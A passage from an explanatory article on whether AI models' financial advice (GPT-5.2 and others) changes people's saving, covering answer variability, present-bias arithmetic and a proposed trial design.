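She can also ask again and may get a different answer. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same request five times, the standard deviation of its recommended spending for the year was typically $3,220. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the highest of five would be about $3,700 above the average. A momentary chooser who keeps asking until she likes the answer can therefore get even a patient adviser to recommend more spending, and she may not notice that she is doing it.

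### Does the advice change anything?

All these figures assume that people follow the advice, but Choukhmane and colleagues didn't test whether they do. About half of the people they surveyed had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months, so even a small effect on each user could matter.

The evidence on how AI advice affects people's choices is thin and mixed. Maier and colleagues (2026) found that it left people's donations unchanged. Choukhmane and colleagues cite work by Moss and colleagues (2026) on an AI-powered investment adviser whose clients did act on its recommendations. Clients who overruled it more got worse returns for the risk they took, but they may have been worse investors to begin with, and all the clients had chosen to use an investment adviser. Mazyaki and colleagues mention a study by Li and Yin (2024) which suggests that AI can make people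 more impatient.

Donations and investments are both imperfect guides to saving, because someone who gives money away doesn't expect it back later, and someone who moves her savings between funds gives up nothing today. The hard part of saving is spending less now, and advice to save may not make that much easier for a user who already agrees with it.

Suppose saving some money means giving up 10 units of enjoyment today for 12 later, and the user's β is 0.75. The later benefit feels like 9 to her, so she spends the money, even if she accepts that saving would be better. Telling her again that the benefit is 12 makes no difference. Advice can change her decision if it shows that she has underestimated the benefit. If she learns that it is really 14, it feels like 10.5 and she saves.

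The same advice could work much better if given in advance, when the sacrifice isn't yet immediate. GPT-5.2's suggestion to automate investments on payday is useful for this reason.

A good test would track people's bank balances as well as their intentions. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive AI advice while planning next month's budget, the same advice just before they spend, or no advice. If only the first group saved more, the advice would be helping planners commit themselves. If both advised groups saved more, it would probably be correcting people's beliefs. The trial should also ask people a year later whether they were glad of the change, because a model with δ above 1 could raise saving and still leave some of them worse off. A similar trial could compare advice about meals given after lunch with advice given just before dinner.

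Until such tests exist, conclusions about the models are safer than conclusions about their users. On money, a typical recent model sides with the planner by default, and may advise more saving than even the planner would want. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that developers haven't specifically trained these general-purpose models to improve household finances, so the extra patience is probably a by-product of other training. *EconEvals* warns that when a user hasn't fully described her preferences, a model will fall back on its own tendencies, and she may wrongly assume it is following hers. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking what she is saving for and how much she wants to spend now before it recommends a figure.
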